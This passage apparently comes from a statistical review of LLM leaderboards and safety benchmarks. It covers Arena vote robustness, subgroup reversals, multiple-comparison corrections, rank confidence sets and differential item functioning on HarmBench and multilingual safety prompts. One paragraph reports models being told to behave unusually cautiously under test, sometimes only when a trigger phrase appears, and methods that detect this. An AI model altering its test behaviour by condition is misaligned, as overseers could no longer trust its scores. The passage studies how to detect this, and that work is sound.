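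Reweighting also magnifies the error in any group that has a larger share of the target mix than of the data. An error of 10 percentage points in the safety group shifts the result by 0.3 points if that group is 3% of the mix, and by 4 points if it is 40%.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues define reliability as the chance that a model completes a given number of future tasks, drawn from the target mix, without a failure. Suppose a model fails on 0.05% of everyday tasks and 1% of safety-relevant ones. Its chance of completing 1,000 tasks without a failure is 46% if 3% of tasks are safety-relevant, but only about 1% if 40% are. The calculation assumes that tasks are independent, as when each starts in a fresh session, so it doesn't apply to an agent that carries its mistakes from one task to the next.

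Poststratification corrects only the shares of the groups. It assumes that the prompts within each group are of the same kind in the data and in the target. Questions about drug doses may come from nurses on shift at a hospital but from curious visitors on a public arena, and no choice of group weights can correct for that difference. Zhang and colleagues derived a way to combine reweighting with cheap signals under the same assumption but have not tested it on real data.

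## Telling a real reversal from noise

Ranks exaggerate small differences between scores. Only six points separated fifth place from tenth on Arena's list of November 2026, so an error of that size can move a model five places. Errors are many times larger in a prompt group with few votes. Analysts have several ways to check whether chance could have produced a reversal, but they disagree about how much evidence to require when checking thousands of possible reversals.

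### Two votes out of 57,477

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, looked for very small sets of votes whose removal would change the top of a leaderboard. Because trying every set would take too long, they estimated how much each vote contributed to the gap between two models, removed the votes that contributed most, and refitted the scores to confirm that the order changed.

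Removing two of 57,477 Arena votes (0.003%) changed the leader from the January 2024 version of GPT-4 to the November 2023 version. The two votes were losses by the November version to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Upsets like these move a score more than expected results do. Removing three votes changed the top five.

If a model has 5,000 votes and wins about 70% of them, one surprising loss lowers its score by less than 0.2 Arena points. Two such votes could swap two models only if they were less than 0.4 points apart, so the two versions were practically tied.

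Finding a few votes whose removal changes the leader doesn't show that the order would probably change if Arena collected its votes again. When Huang and colleagues removed a random 1% of the votes, the leader stayed first in 77 of 100 trials. In the same checks on basketball results, removing 17 chosen games out of 109,892 changed the top NBA team, but removing a random 1%, or about 1,100 games, never did.

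In their slides for the ICLR 2026 conference, Huang and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that a finding is questionable if removing less than 1% of the data overturns it. For two models that face only each other, the smallest share of votes whose removal would produce a tie equals the winner's margin, which is 1% for a win rate of 50.5% and 30% for a win rate of 65%. So the rule mostly identifies small leads, and it doesn't show whether a lead is due to chance. In the earlier example, B beat A in 26 of 40 votes on safety-relevant prompts. B would stay ahead after the removal of any 11 votes, but votes between two evenly matched models would split at least as unevenly as 26 to 14 about 8% of the time.

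### How many votes a reversal takes

Suppose A's true win rate against B in a prompt group is p. To have an 80% chance of telling p from 50% in a test at the 5% level, an analyst needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / (p − ½)²

votes on that pair in that group. The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. The last column of the table assumes that the group makes up 3% of traffic.

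| A's true win rate in the group | Votes needed in the group | Votes needed on the pair overall |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 784 | 26,000 |
| 40% | 196 | 6,500 |
| 30% | 49 | 1,600 |

Arena's 9.2 million votes in November 2026 came to about 100 for each pair of models, or three per pair in a group of that size. A Bradley–Terry fit needs fewer votes on each pair, because votes against other models also help place A and B. If 427 models shared the votes evenly and the formula held within the group, telling 45% from 50% would take about 1,570 votes per model in the group, or about 11 million votes in all, slightly more than Arena had.

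Large reversals are therefore detectable for many pairs of models, but small ones on rare prompts mostly aren't. Missing these small reversals matters less, since a model that loses 55% of comparisons on harmful requests is a less urgent concern than one that loses 70%.

It takes fewer votes to show that A does worse in one group than elsewhere than to show that A loses in that group. If A wins 55% of everyday comparisons and 45% of safety-relevant ones, and there are plenty of everyday votes, about 196 safety votes would be enough to detect the difference of 10 percentage points. Showing that A loses on safety would take about 784.

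Medical statisticians make the same distinction. *Assessing subgroup effects with binary data* gives tamoxifen as an example of a quantitative interaction, because it helps patients with two types of breast cancer but helps those with one type more. In a qualitative interaction, which is closer to a crossover, a treatment helps one group but is useless or harmful in another.

*Statistical aspects of prognostic factor studies in oncology* recommends testing the difference between groups directly. A common mistake is to test each group separately and compare the results. A's lead can be significant on coding but not on medicine just because the medical group has fewer votes.

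### Thousands of chances for a false reversal

The 2025 Arena release has 52 models, which make 1,326 pairs. Comparing each pair in ten prompt groups gives 13,260 comparisons. If all 52 models were equally good at everything, about 660 of these comparisons would be significant at the 5% level, and roughly half of those would be false reversals of the overall order. Real differences between models make false reversals rarer, but closely matched models would still produce many.

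The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 13,260 tests, a lead must be at least 4.6 standard errors from zero to count as significant, instead of 1.96. This raises the required number of votes from the 784 in the table to about 3,000.

The classic warning comes from ISIS-2, a trial of aspirin in about 17,000 patients with suspected heart attacks. Peto (2011), in *Current misconception 3*, gives the deaths in the first month:

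| Star sign | Deaths with aspirin | Deaths without |
|---|---|---|
| Libra or Gemini | 150 | 147 |
| All other signs | 654 | 869 |
| All patients | 804 | 1,016 |

In one trial, aspirin clearly saved lives overall but looked useless for patients born under Libra or Gemini. The researchers had divided the patients by all twelve star signs and combined the signs with the least promising results to show how easily a search through subgroups can mislead.

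Testing the difference between the groups would not have exposed the trick. If each row had equal numbers of patients with and without aspirin, a test comparing the first row with the second gives a p-value of about 0.02. That is less convincing than it looks, because there are 66 ways to choose two signs out of twelve.

Mistakes like this have affected patients. According to *A Critical Examination of Subgroup Analyses*, a 1978 study suggested that aspirin didn't prevent strokes in women who had had a mini-stroke. The trial included only 179 women, but US regulators approved aspirin for this use in men only and didn't extend the approval to women until 1998.

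Peto advises doctors to rely mainly on a trial's overall result, even when treating particular subgroups. He makes an exception for a single subgroup that the researchers named in advance, if they had good reason to expect a difference and predicted its direction. Harmful requests fit this exception much better than star signs do, because developers deliberately train models to handle them differently. An analyst without a prediction can search for reversals in half of the votes and test the few best candidates on the other half.

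### Gail and Simon's test

Gail and Simon published a test for qualitative interactions in 1985. Its null hypothesis is that the effects all point the same way, as *Sex differences in cancer mechanisms* describes for two groups. For two language models, this means that one is better in every prompt group.

The analyst starts with A's log-odds of beating B in each group, D_g, and its standard error, s_g. The next step is to add up the evidence for each model separately:

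Q₊ = Σ (D_g / s_g)² over the groups where A leads,
Q₋ = Σ (D_g / s_g)² over the groups where B leads.

A crossover needs good evidence on both sides, so the test uses the smaller of the two sums. At the 5% level, this sum must exceed 2.71 with two groups and 10.99 with ten.

Suppose A has won 550 of 1,000 everyday votes and 14 of 40 safety-relevant ones. Q₊ is 10.0 and Q₋ is 3.5. The smaller sum exceeds the threshold of 2.71, so the test finds a crossover. If the safety group were instead one of ten groups, with A ahead in the other nine, Q₋ would still be 3.5 but the threshold would rise to 10.99, and the test would not find a crossover. At the same 35% win rate, finding one would take about 126 safety votes.

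The star signs fail the test even when they are combined into two groups, because the evidence that aspirin harms people born under Libra or Gemini adds up to only 0.03.

*Subgroup analyses in confirmatory clinical trials* describes this test and a common alternative as biased and not very powerful. A biased test can have a lower chance of detecting a real crossover than its 5% error rate. With two groups, each model must lead in one of them by at least 1.645 standard errors. If the models are almost tied in both groups, this happens only about 0.5% of the time. A negative result is therefore weak evidence that no crossover exists. The thresholds are also valid only if the groups have separate votes, so the test doesn't suit Arena's overlapping tags.

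### Reversals among AI judges

An analyst comparing many pairs of models also has to correct for the number of pairs. Mahmood, Abdaljalil and Kurban (2026) did this in *Rank Reversal in Multilingual LLM Judges*, where six language models scored the same software agents' work on 55 tasks in eight languages. On a scale from 0 to 100, GPT-4o's scores were 35.6 points higher than GPT-5.4's in English but 11.3 points lower in Spanish.

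To claim a reversal, the researchers needed one language in which the first judge scored significantly higher and another in which the second did. They ran a one-sided test in each and took the larger p-value as the p-value for the reversal. This is an intersection-union test, which needs no correction for using two tests because both results must be significant.

Six judges make 15 pairs. To correct for testing all 15, Mahmood and colleagues used the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which limits the false discovery rate, the average share of claimed findings that are false. The method sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that is no greater than 0.05 times its position divided by 15. That p-value and all those before it count as significant. Seven of the 15 pairs were significant.

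The correction accounts for testing 15 pairs but not for the choice of languages. For each pair, the researchers picked the two languages with the most strongly opposed results, then tested the reversal on the same data. Multiplying each p-value by eight is a simple way to allow for this, since the evidence on either side could have come from any of the eight languages. Five of the seven reversals would still pass, but DeepSeek's reversals with GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet would fail.

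These rankings show which judges give higher scores, not which are more accurate. But if a leaderboard used GPT-4o to mark English answers and GPT-5.4 to mark Spanish ones, differences between the judges could look like differences between the models they marked.

### Confidence sets for ranks

A rank confidence set lists the positions a model could hold, given the uncertainty in the data. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* builds these sets from intervals for the differences between models' scores. To place A among ten models, the analyst calculates an interval for A's lead over each of the other nine. If three models are clearly better than A, two are clearly worse and four are too close to call, A's rank is between fourth and eighth. With M models in all, the set runs from

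(number clearly better) + 1 to M − (number clearly worse).

For all nine intervals to be right at once 95% of the time, each has to be wider than an ordinary 95% interval. The analyst simulates the errors in all nine differences many times and records the largest error each time, measured in standard errors. The 95th percentile of these largest errors sets the width.

Checking whether two models' margins of error overlap is less accurate than calculating the margin of error for the difference between their scores. Suppose two scores are 16 points apart and each has a margin of 10 points. The margins overlap, but if the errors are independent, the margin for the difference is only about 14 points, so the lead is significant if it is the only comparison tested.

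A *marginal* confidence set has a 95% chance of containing one model's true rank. *Simultaneous* sets have a 95% chance of containing every model's true rank at once. The software package *csranks* (2024) calculates both. For ten models, simultaneous sets require comparing 45 pairs of models instead of nine. A Bonferroni correction for the extra comparisons raises the lead needed to separate two models from about 2.8 to 3.3 standard errors. Covering ten prompt tags as well would raise it to about 3.9.

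These guarantees hold only for large samples, which is a problem for small groups of safety prompts. *Finite- and Large-Sample Inference for Ranks using Multinomial Data* (2024) gives a version that works for samples of any size, but it is designed for data in which each person picks one option from a list, such as a political party. Votes between pairs of models have a different form.

On about 140,000 Arena votes, the marginal sets for ten models and ten tags contained an average of 6.75 of the ten possible positions. Only two of the 100 sets contained a single position, which was first for Grok-4 on specificity and last for Amazon Nova Pro on creativity. The sets were narrowest for code, averaging 5.3 positions, and widest for problem solving and technical accuracy, averaging 7.6.

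Grok-4's reversal between specificity and problem solving still stands out, because it clearly beat five models on specificity and clearly lost to the same five on problem solving. If an analyst had chosen Grok-4 and these two tags in advance, both sets would contain its true ranks with a probability of at least 90%. But among 100 marginal sets, we could expect as many as five to miss the true rank. Sets that covered every model and tag at once would be wider and might not confirm all five swaps.

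### When users within a group disagree

With enough votes, all these methods can show which model wins more often in a group, but not which has the higher average utility. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) studied how many votes would be enough if the same user could compare the same two models on the same task several times.

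They assume that the Bradley–Terry formula holds for each user and task. If A wins with probability p and B with probability q, the difference in utility is then proportional to the log-odds of p, which equal

(p − q) + (p² − q²)/2 + (p³ − q³)/3 + …

The chance that A wins three votes in a row is p³, so three votes from one user on one task are enough to estimate the third term without bias. A single vote gives only the first term. With d votes, the estimate omits the terms after the dth, and their sum shrinks exponentially as d grows.

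The number of repeated votes therefore has to grow only with the logarithm of 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest gap in average utility between two models. Aiyer and Shao prove that no method can do better. If utilities run from 0 to 1 and the largest possible difference gives a 73% chance of winning, their limit on the remaining error is about 0.02 with ten votes and 0.0005 with twenty. The number of different users and tasks in their method grows much faster, with 1/Δ², so halving the gap requires about four times as many.

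A randomised version of the method collects few votes from most users and many from a handful. In simulations with invented users, it averaged between 1 and 2.24 votes per user and task. The theory requires repeated votes to be independent, but someone who sees the same two answers again will probably vote the same way, so a website would have to generate new answers each time. Arena's early data had fewer than three votes per user across all prompts. Even a statistically certain reversal in such data can be only a reversal in win rates.

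### Hierarchical models instead of corrections

In *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*, Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009) argue that analysts should usually fit a hierarchical model instead of correcting for the number of tests. Corrections guard against finding a difference where there is none, but two schools, or two language models, are almost never exactly equal. Gelman and colleagues worry more about getting the sign of a difference wrong, which on a leaderboard would mean ranking the worse model above the better one.

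A Bonferroni correction leaves each estimate unchanged and widens its interval, whereas a hierarchical model shrinks the estimates toward each other, so fewer differences look large. On school mathematics scores from US states, which really differ a lot, the hierarchical model supported more confident comparisons than a false discovery rate correction did.

A test of the argument used simulated data on coaching for a college admission test in eight schools. The true effects varied little between schools compared with the sampling error. Without correction, 7% of comparisons between two schools were significant, and only 63% of those had the right sign. With a hierarchical model, 0.5% were significant, and 89% of those had the right sign. At least one comparison was significant in 47% of the simulations without correction and in 5% with the hierarchical model.

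They do accept correction for multiple comparisons in some cases. One study claimed that attractive parents have more daughters, based on a comparison chosen from about 20 possible ones. Real differences in sex ratios are tiny, so the assumption of no difference is nearly true, and with a Bonferroni correction the result would not have been statistically significant.

The hierarchical model does better in the simulation partly because the schools' true effects came from the same kind of distribution the model assumes. A group of safety prompts may not resemble the other groups. The table shows three analyses of A's 14 wins in 40 votes. The last uses A's overall win rate of 55% as the prediction and sets t, the typical difference between groups, to 0.2.

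| Method | A's estimated win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 40 votes alone | 35% | 22% to 51% |
| Bonferroni correction for ten groups | 35% | 18% to 58% |
| Hierarchical model | 49.5% | 41% to 58% |

If A's true win rate in this group is 35%, the hierarchical interval excludes it, while the Bonferroni interval contains it but is too wide to show which model is better. A hierarchical model is the better choice for exploring many everyday groups. For a safety group that the analyst named in advance, there is a good case for also testing the group's own votes at the ordinary 5% level, without correcting for the other comparisons.

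The two methods would agree if there were more votes. With 140 wins in 400 votes, the Bonferroni interval would run from 29% to 42% and the hierarchical one from 35% to 44%. Both intervals would be below 50%, so B would be ahead under either method.

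## Testing whether single prompts favour some models at equal overall score

The tests so far compare models on groups of prompts chosen by an analyst. Such a group can still contain a few prompts on which one developer's models do unusually well or badly, perhaps because of a bad translation. Educational testers look for questions like these by analysing differential item functioning (DIF). They check whether students of equal overall ability but different backgrounds get a given question right equally often. For language models, the prompts are the questions, or *items*, and the models are the test-takers. The groups compared can be developers or prompt languages.

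### Ability, difficulty and discrimination

A DIF analysis needs an estimate of overall ability, which often comes from item response theory (IRT). The simplest version is the Bradley–Terry formula with an item in place of the opposing model. Each model j has an ability θ_j, each item i has a difficulty b_i, and the difference θ_j − b_i is the log-odds that the model passes the item. On a safety benchmark, a pass usually means a safe answer, so "ability" means a tendency to answer safely. A difficult item draws unsafe answers even from fairly safe models.

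Many studies add a discrimination a_i, which determines how sharply an item separates stronger models from weaker ones:

P(model j passes item i) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a_i(θ_j − b_i))).

When a_i is 1, a model one unit above the item's difficulty passes 73% of the time, and a model one unit below passes 27%. When a_i is 3, the figures are 95% and 5%. When it is 0.2, they are 55% and 45%, so a pass is weak evidence of ability. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) found that many items with low discrimination have a wrong answer marked as correct.

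IRT can also separate models with nearly equal pass rates. In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) tested 77 models on 1,000 adversarial prompts from Anthropic, and 67 passed more than 95% of them. The estimated abilities of those 67 ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. But differences at the top depend on very few prompts, since a pass rate of 95.7% corresponds to 43 failures and 99.9% to one.

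Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* that both versions assume a model with higher ability has a better chance on every item. This assumption rules out crossovers, and a DIF analysis checks it one item at a time.

### Lower ability or an unusual item

Suppose developer X's models refuse 80% of harmful requests and developer Y's refuse 60%. On a request about picking locks, X's models refuse 75% of the time and Y's refuse 50%. This gap is differential item functioning (DIF) only if Y's models refuse the request less often than X's models with the same overall refusal rate. Otherwise, it just reflects that Y's models are more compliant in general.

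Groups of models can differ greatly in ability without detectable differential item functioning (DIF). In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) compared 48 closed models with 33 open-weight ones on HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests. The closed models passed 77.6% of items on average and the open-weight ones 50.7%. Yet among models of equal estimated ability, the difference between the two groups did not exceed the researchers' cutoff on any item.

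When the groups are languages, the analyst tests the same models in every language, like giving bilingual students both versions of an exam. The analyst checks whether an item is harder in one language than its difficulty in another would predict.

### The Mantel–Haenszel procedure

Stewart and colleagues mainly used the Mantel–Haenszel procedure, which has four steps for each item:

1. Estimate each model's overall ability from its answers to all the items.
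2. Sort the models into bands of similar ability. Stewart and colleagues used three.
3. In each band s, count how many of X's models pass the item (A_s) and fail it (B_s), and how many of Y's pass it (C_s) and fail it (D_s). Let N_s be the total of the four counts.
4. Combine the bands into one odds ratio:

α = Σ_s (A_s D_s / N_s) / Σ_s (B_s C_s / N_s).

At equal ability, an α of 1 means the two developers' models have the same odds of passing, and an α of 2 means X's models have twice the odds.

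Here is an invented item with 20 models from each developer:

| Ability band | X passes | X fails | Y passes | Y fails | A × D / N | B × C / N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 4 | 6 | 1 | 3 | 0.86 | 0.43 |
| Middle | 4 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| High | 4 | 0 | 8 | 2 | 0.57 | 0.00 |
| All | 12 | 8 | 12 | 8 | 2.43 | 0.93 |

Models from developers X and Y both pass this item 60% of the time. But X has more models in the low band, and its models pass the item more often than Y's in every band. The odds ratio is 2.43/0.93, or about 2.6.

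With only 40 models, this estimate is very imprecise. A standard 95% interval for the odds ratio runs from about 0.5 to 14, so the item might not favour X at all. If the analyst tested 398 such items with a Bonferroni correction, the odds ratio would have to reach about 26 to count as significant.

Stewart and colleagues set their cutoff by simulation instead. They used the fitted IRT model to generate 5,000 sets of results in which the developer made no difference, and recorded the largest |log α| on any item in each set. The cutoff was the value that only 5% of these maxima exceeded. An item with |log α| above the cutoff gets a *flag*.

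As a check, they used logistic regression, which uses a model's ability and developer to predict whether it passes an item, without dividing the models into bands. Neither test is good at finding an item that favours one developer among weak models and another among strong ones, because the two effects can cancel. A regression can test for this if it lets the developer's effect vary with ability.

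### The audit of HELM Safety

Stewart and colleagues published these tests in October 2026 as an audit of HELM Safety, a Stanford leaderboard that averages five benchmarks into one safety score. They wanted to know whether any part of the leaderboard measures a single trait they call *harmful refusal*, a model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests. Four of the five benchmarks looked like plausible measures of this trait.

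Three of those four were saturated. Almost all of the 81 models in the audit, which ranged from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1, passed almost every item in these three, and the average pass rates were between 92% and 94%. Only HarmBench, with an average of 67%, varied enough to analyse. Two AI judges marked the answers, and Stewart and colleagues counted an answer as a pass only if both gave it full marks.

That left 398 usable HarmBench items of three kinds. The 199 *standard* items are direct harmful requests, the 99 *contextual* items place such a request in a longer scenario, and the 100 *copyright* items ask for protected text.

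Before testing for DIF, the researchers checked whether one ability could explain the results. They hid a fifth of the answers, fitted IRT models to the rest, and predicted the hidden ones. The best IRT model with a single ability had a loss of 0.322, compared with 0.693 for predicting 50% on every answer. Giving each tested model separate abilities for standard, contextual and copyright items lowered the loss to 0.258.

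Ability on copyright items correlated with the other two abilities at only 0.45 and 0.60, while those two correlated with each other at 0.79. Stewart and colleagues suggest that whether a model reproduces protected text depends mostly on what it memorised in training and much less on whether it recognises harm. When they removed the copyright items, two abilities still predicted better than one in all five trials, although the loss fell only from 0.293 to 0.278.

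They then compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models. The last column below counts the items that passed a weaker cutoff, which each item has a 5% chance of passing if the developer makes no difference.

| Models matched on | Items | Flags, Mantel–Haenszel | Flags, logistic regression | Items past the weaker cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single score | 398 | 13 | 17 | 94 |
| Standard score | 199 | 0 | 2 | 27 |
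| Contextual score | 99 | 1 | 0 | 16 |
| Copyright score | 100 | 0 | 0 | 7 |

Matching models on overall score flagged 13 items, while matching them on their score for the same kind of item flagged at most one per kind. The second method corrected for fewer items at a time, which makes each item easier to flag, so a stricter test doesn't explain the drop. The likely reason is that models with equal overall scores often had different strengths. If one developer's models are better at withholding protected text and another's at refusing direct requests, many items will seem to favour one developer or the other.

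Some of the 13 flags may instead come from poor matching. The IRT model with one ability and varying discriminations had a loss of 0.470 on the hidden answers, far worse than the 0.330 of the simpler model, in which all discriminations are equal. It also fitted the training data worse, which shouldn't happen because the simpler model is a special case of it. The software probably didn't find the best fit, and the audit seems to have taken its single scores from this poor one.

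### Why missing flags don't rule out a real difference

Stewart and colleagues compute their narrower scores from the same items they are testing, so matching models on those scores can hide a real difference between OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. They therefore don't conclude that the two developers' models behave alike within each kind of item.

HarmBench has 67 items on cybercrime. Suppose a model from X and a model from Y each pass 270 of the 398 items, but X's model passes 60 of the cybercrime items and Y's only 40. If the analyst matches models on overall score, the two count as equal and the cybercrime items appear to favour X. If the analyst matches on the cybercrime score instead, X's model is compared with other models that pass about 60 of those items, so the DIF disappears even though X's model is more careful about cybercrime than Y's.

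When Stewart and colleagues matched models within seven harm domains, only cybercrime still had items flagged by Mantel–Haenszel. That method flagged two cybercrime items, and logistic regression flagged four. The flagged cybercrime items differ between the developers by more than the other cybercrime items do. Logistic regression also flagged one misinformation item.

After matching within the three kinds of item, 50 items still passed the weaker cutoff, compared with about 20 expected by chance. This excess suggests that the strict cutoff missed some smaller differences, as we would expect with only 32 models. It isn't proof of DIF, because results on different items are related and the count can vary a lot by chance.

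### Several abilities across eight benchmarks

A score that combines several benchmarks is even less likely to measure one ability. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (August 2026), Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues reported results from eight safety benchmarks and up to 192 models. They estimated a separate ability for each benchmark, then used the 134 models with complete results to look for a small number of factors that could explain how the eight abilities correlate.

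One factor explained 47% of the variance, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. The three factors were labelled refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Refusal strictness and truthfulness were almost uncorrelated, so knowing how strictly a model refuses is almost no help in predicting how truthful it is.

The contextual-harm factor is the least certain of the three. It depends mainly on AdvBench and Health-ORSC, the only two of the eight benchmarks that use string matching, in which a program marks answers by searching for set phrases. The factor may therefore partly reflect the marking method. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say they can't cleanly decide between two factors and three.

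The clearest result is a trade-off between refusing harmful requests, which HarmBench and SORRY-Bench reward, and answering harmless requests that look harmful, which OR-Bench-Hard rewards. Abilities on the first two benchmarks correlated at 0.89, and both correlated negatively with ability on OR-Bench-Hard, between −0.67 and −0.77. A strict model and a permissive one can therefore have the same average score. If an analyst matched models on that average, harmful requests would appear to favour strict models and harmless requests would appear to favour permissive ones, even if every item worked as intended.

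The same fitted statistical models can also check a language model instead of an item. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues told language models that they were being tested and should be as cautious as possible, either on every item, only in their weakest category of harm, or only when a trigger phrase appeared. They looked for unlikely patterns, such as a model failing easy items while passing hard ones. At a cutoff that wrongly flagged 10% of ordinary models, this method caught 90% of the runs with extra caution in one category and 97% of those with a trigger phrase. It caught only 35% of the runs with extra caution throughout, because a uniformly cautious model looks like an ordinary model of higher ability. Also comparing each model with its own earlier results raised detection to at least 94% in all three cases.

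### The same prompt in different languages

In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) measured how often translation changes an item's difficulty. They tested about 100 models with fewer than 20 billion parameters on 250 school maths problems in 11 languages and 400 knowledge questions in seven. They compared each item's difficulty in each language with its difficulty in English, after adjusting for how much harder the language was overall.

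On average, 48.3% of the maths items and 31.8% of the knowledge items had shifted significantly. The average shift was 1.14 units for maths and 1.50 units for knowledge. A shift of 1.14 units is enough to lower a 50% pass rate to 24% or raise it to 76%. The share of knowledge items that shifted ranged from 21% in Spanish to 69% in Swahili. These items test maths and knowledge, so the rates may be different for safety prompts.

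DIF between languages can be very common without changing a ranking. If a bad translation makes an item harder for every model by the same amount, the best model on that item is still the best. Two models can change places only if the change of language affects one more than the other.

Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, separate these effects for safety. In their IRT model, the log-odds that model j answers prompt i safely in language L are

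α_i [(θ_j + δ_jL) − (β_i + γ_L + τ_iL)].

Here α_i is the prompt's discrimination, θ_j is the model's ability in English and β_i is the prompt's difficulty in English. The overall difficulty of language L is γ_L, and τ_iL is the extra difficulty of this prompt in that language, which is the DIF. The change in the model's ability from English to language L is δ_jL. Only δ_jL can reverse the order of two models, because γ_L and τ_iL are the same for every model.

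They tested 61 configurations of 16 models, with up to four settings per model, on 315 harmful prompts in ten languages, and collected ten answers to each prompt, or 1.9 million responses in total. Of the 61 configurations, 22 failed most often in English, including all 16 Grok and all four DeepSeek configurations. Earlier work had led them to expect the most failures in languages with little training data, such as Swahili and Javanese, and GPT models often fitted that pattern. Grok gave unsafe answers to 22.0% of prompts in English and 12.3% in Bengali. Only about 2% of Grok's answers suggested that it had misunderstood the prompt, too few to explain the difference.

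Differences like these could reverse the ranking of two models that are close in English. This is most likely between Claude and DeepSeek models, since their overall failure rates were similar (2.3% to 4.4% for Claude and about 3% for DeepSeek) and their safety mostly changed in opposite directions outside English. However, the pattern varied by dataset. On a second dataset, 22 of 53 configurations again failed most in English, but eight fewer of them were from Grok and eight more were from GPT.

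The DIF estimates also helped find faulty prompts. Among the 50 most extreme gaps, native speakers found six severe mistranslations, including one that turned "hot-wire a car" into "warm a car". Overall, translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ_iL. The speakers also reviewed 30 extreme cases with perfect translations and judged that 12 involved ideas foreign to the culture or a phrasing that no longer sounded threatening.

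### Matching scores that contain the bias

DIF analysis is partly circular, because the score used to match the models includes the items being tested. Suppose a model from X and a model from Y are equally able, but enough items unfairly favour X to give its model five extra passes. The analyst will then match X's model with a Y model that is more able. On the fair items, that Y model will do better, so those items will appear to favour Y.

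The usual remedy is to find *anchor items* that behave the same way in every group and use them to set the scale. The data alone can't identify them. Suppose half the prompts become one unit harder in Swahili and the rest stay the same. The results would be the same if the models were one unit less able in Swahili, the first half of the prompts were unchanged, and the other half were one unit easier. To choose between these explanations, the analyst needs an assumption, usually that most prompts have not changed or that the changes roughly cancel out.

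Zhang and colleagues chose as anchors the 40 prompts whose behaviour differed least between English and the other languages. They also used a form of shrinkage that pulls most of the gaps towards zero. To test their choice of anchors, they simulated data in which they knew which prompts had a gap:

| Share of prompts with a gap | Faulty anchors, gaps in both directions equally | Faulty anchors, all gaps in one direction |
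|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| 25% | 1% | 8% |
| 40% | 2% | 34% |
| 50% | 4% | 60% |

In the worst case, the method did worse than picking anchors at random, which would have made 50% of them faulty. Most prompts in that case had either shifted together or not shifted at all, so the method could not reliably identify which half was normal. When half the prompts had a gap, in the proportions Zhang and colleagues estimated from their real data (59% harder and 41% easier), 27% of the anchors were faulty.

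A traditional procedure that removes suspect prompts in repeated rounds left no anchors, because almost every prompt behaved differently in at least one of the ten languages. Mantel–Haenszel gave no result for about 32% of prompt–language combinations, because some ability bands had too few passes or failures.

### Few models, many of them related

Item estimates can be unstable for benchmarks, which may have more items than models, whereas exams often have thousands of test-takers. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models into two random halves, picked the 25 AdvBench items with the highest discrimination in one half, and re-estimated those items' discrimination in the other. On average the items kept only 28% of their discrimination. A prior that penalises extreme values raised this to 68%.

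Many models are also closely related. The 11 Anthropic models in the HELM audit include Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 twice each, with and without extended thinking. If one version responds oddly to a prompt, the other probably will too, and the test will count the same oddity twice. Stewart and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated the number of flags under the single score. Zhang and colleagues' 61 configurations have the same problem, although the share that failed most in English was nearly the same, at six of 16, when they used one configuration per model.

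Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, reduced the problem by splitting the models by the account that published them. They looked for DIF between five model families, including Llama and Qwen, in half of the accounts and checked it in the other half. Items that favoured a family in one half tended to favour it in the other, with correlations between 0.31 and 0.59. So at least some of this DIF isn't due to a single publisher's models, although models from different publishers can still descend from the same original model.

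### What DIF adds to a ranking

Zheng and Yang also tested whether DIF affects rankings. On five benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, they kept the half of the items with the least DIF between model families and ranked the models again. The new rankings were close to the old ones, and only 2.5% to 4.2% of pairs from different families changed places. The share was much higher among pairs that had been within one percentage point of each other. The table compares these results with the typical result of keeping a random half of the items with the same mix of topics and difficulty.

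| Benchmark | Near-ties reversed, low-DIF items | Near-ties reversed, random items |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 47.1% | 18.5% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 42.1% | 25.2% |
| MMLU | 40.7% | 16.3% |
| HellaSwag | 30.9% | 11.4% |
| WinoGrande | 33.8% | 34.7% |

When two models were nearly tied on MMLU-Pro, their original order predicted their order on the low-DIF items only slightly better than chance. No family gained on every benchmark, and Zheng and Yang don't claim that the low-DIF items are a better test. Their results show that the order of nearly tied models can depend on which items a benchmark includes, even when the topics stay the same.

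Such differences can have a trivial cause, such as which answer option is correct. Luo and colleagues compared two versions of Mistral 7B that were only 17 correct answers apart on 5,761 reasoning questions. On one task, the first version did about 30 percentage points better when the right answer was A, and the second did about 35 points better when it was C. Another pair of models were 14 correct answers apart. Removing the estimated effect of which option was correct moved them hundreds of places in opposite directions in a ranking of 1,348.

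A table of group rankings might show that Y's models do worse than X's on cybercrime. A differential item functioning (DIF) analysis can help show whether the gap comes from most of the 67 items or from just two. If it comes from two, an analyst could read them for a mistranslation, an ambiguous request or a marking error. The analysis can also indicate that a single score mixes several abilities, as it did for HarmBench.

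But DIF can't show which model is safer. In the HELM audit, the closed models passed 27 percentage points more items than the open ones, yet no item was flagged. DIF also measures each item relative to the rest of the test. If two models have equal pass rates and one does better on cybercrime, the other must do better elsewhere, and DIF can't show which of these matters more. A flag doesn't mean that the item is unfair, either. If one developer has trained its models to refuse requests for malware more firmly, the flagged items may be the best evidence of that difference, and removing them would make the models look more alike than they are.

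## What preference votes measure on safety-relevant prompts

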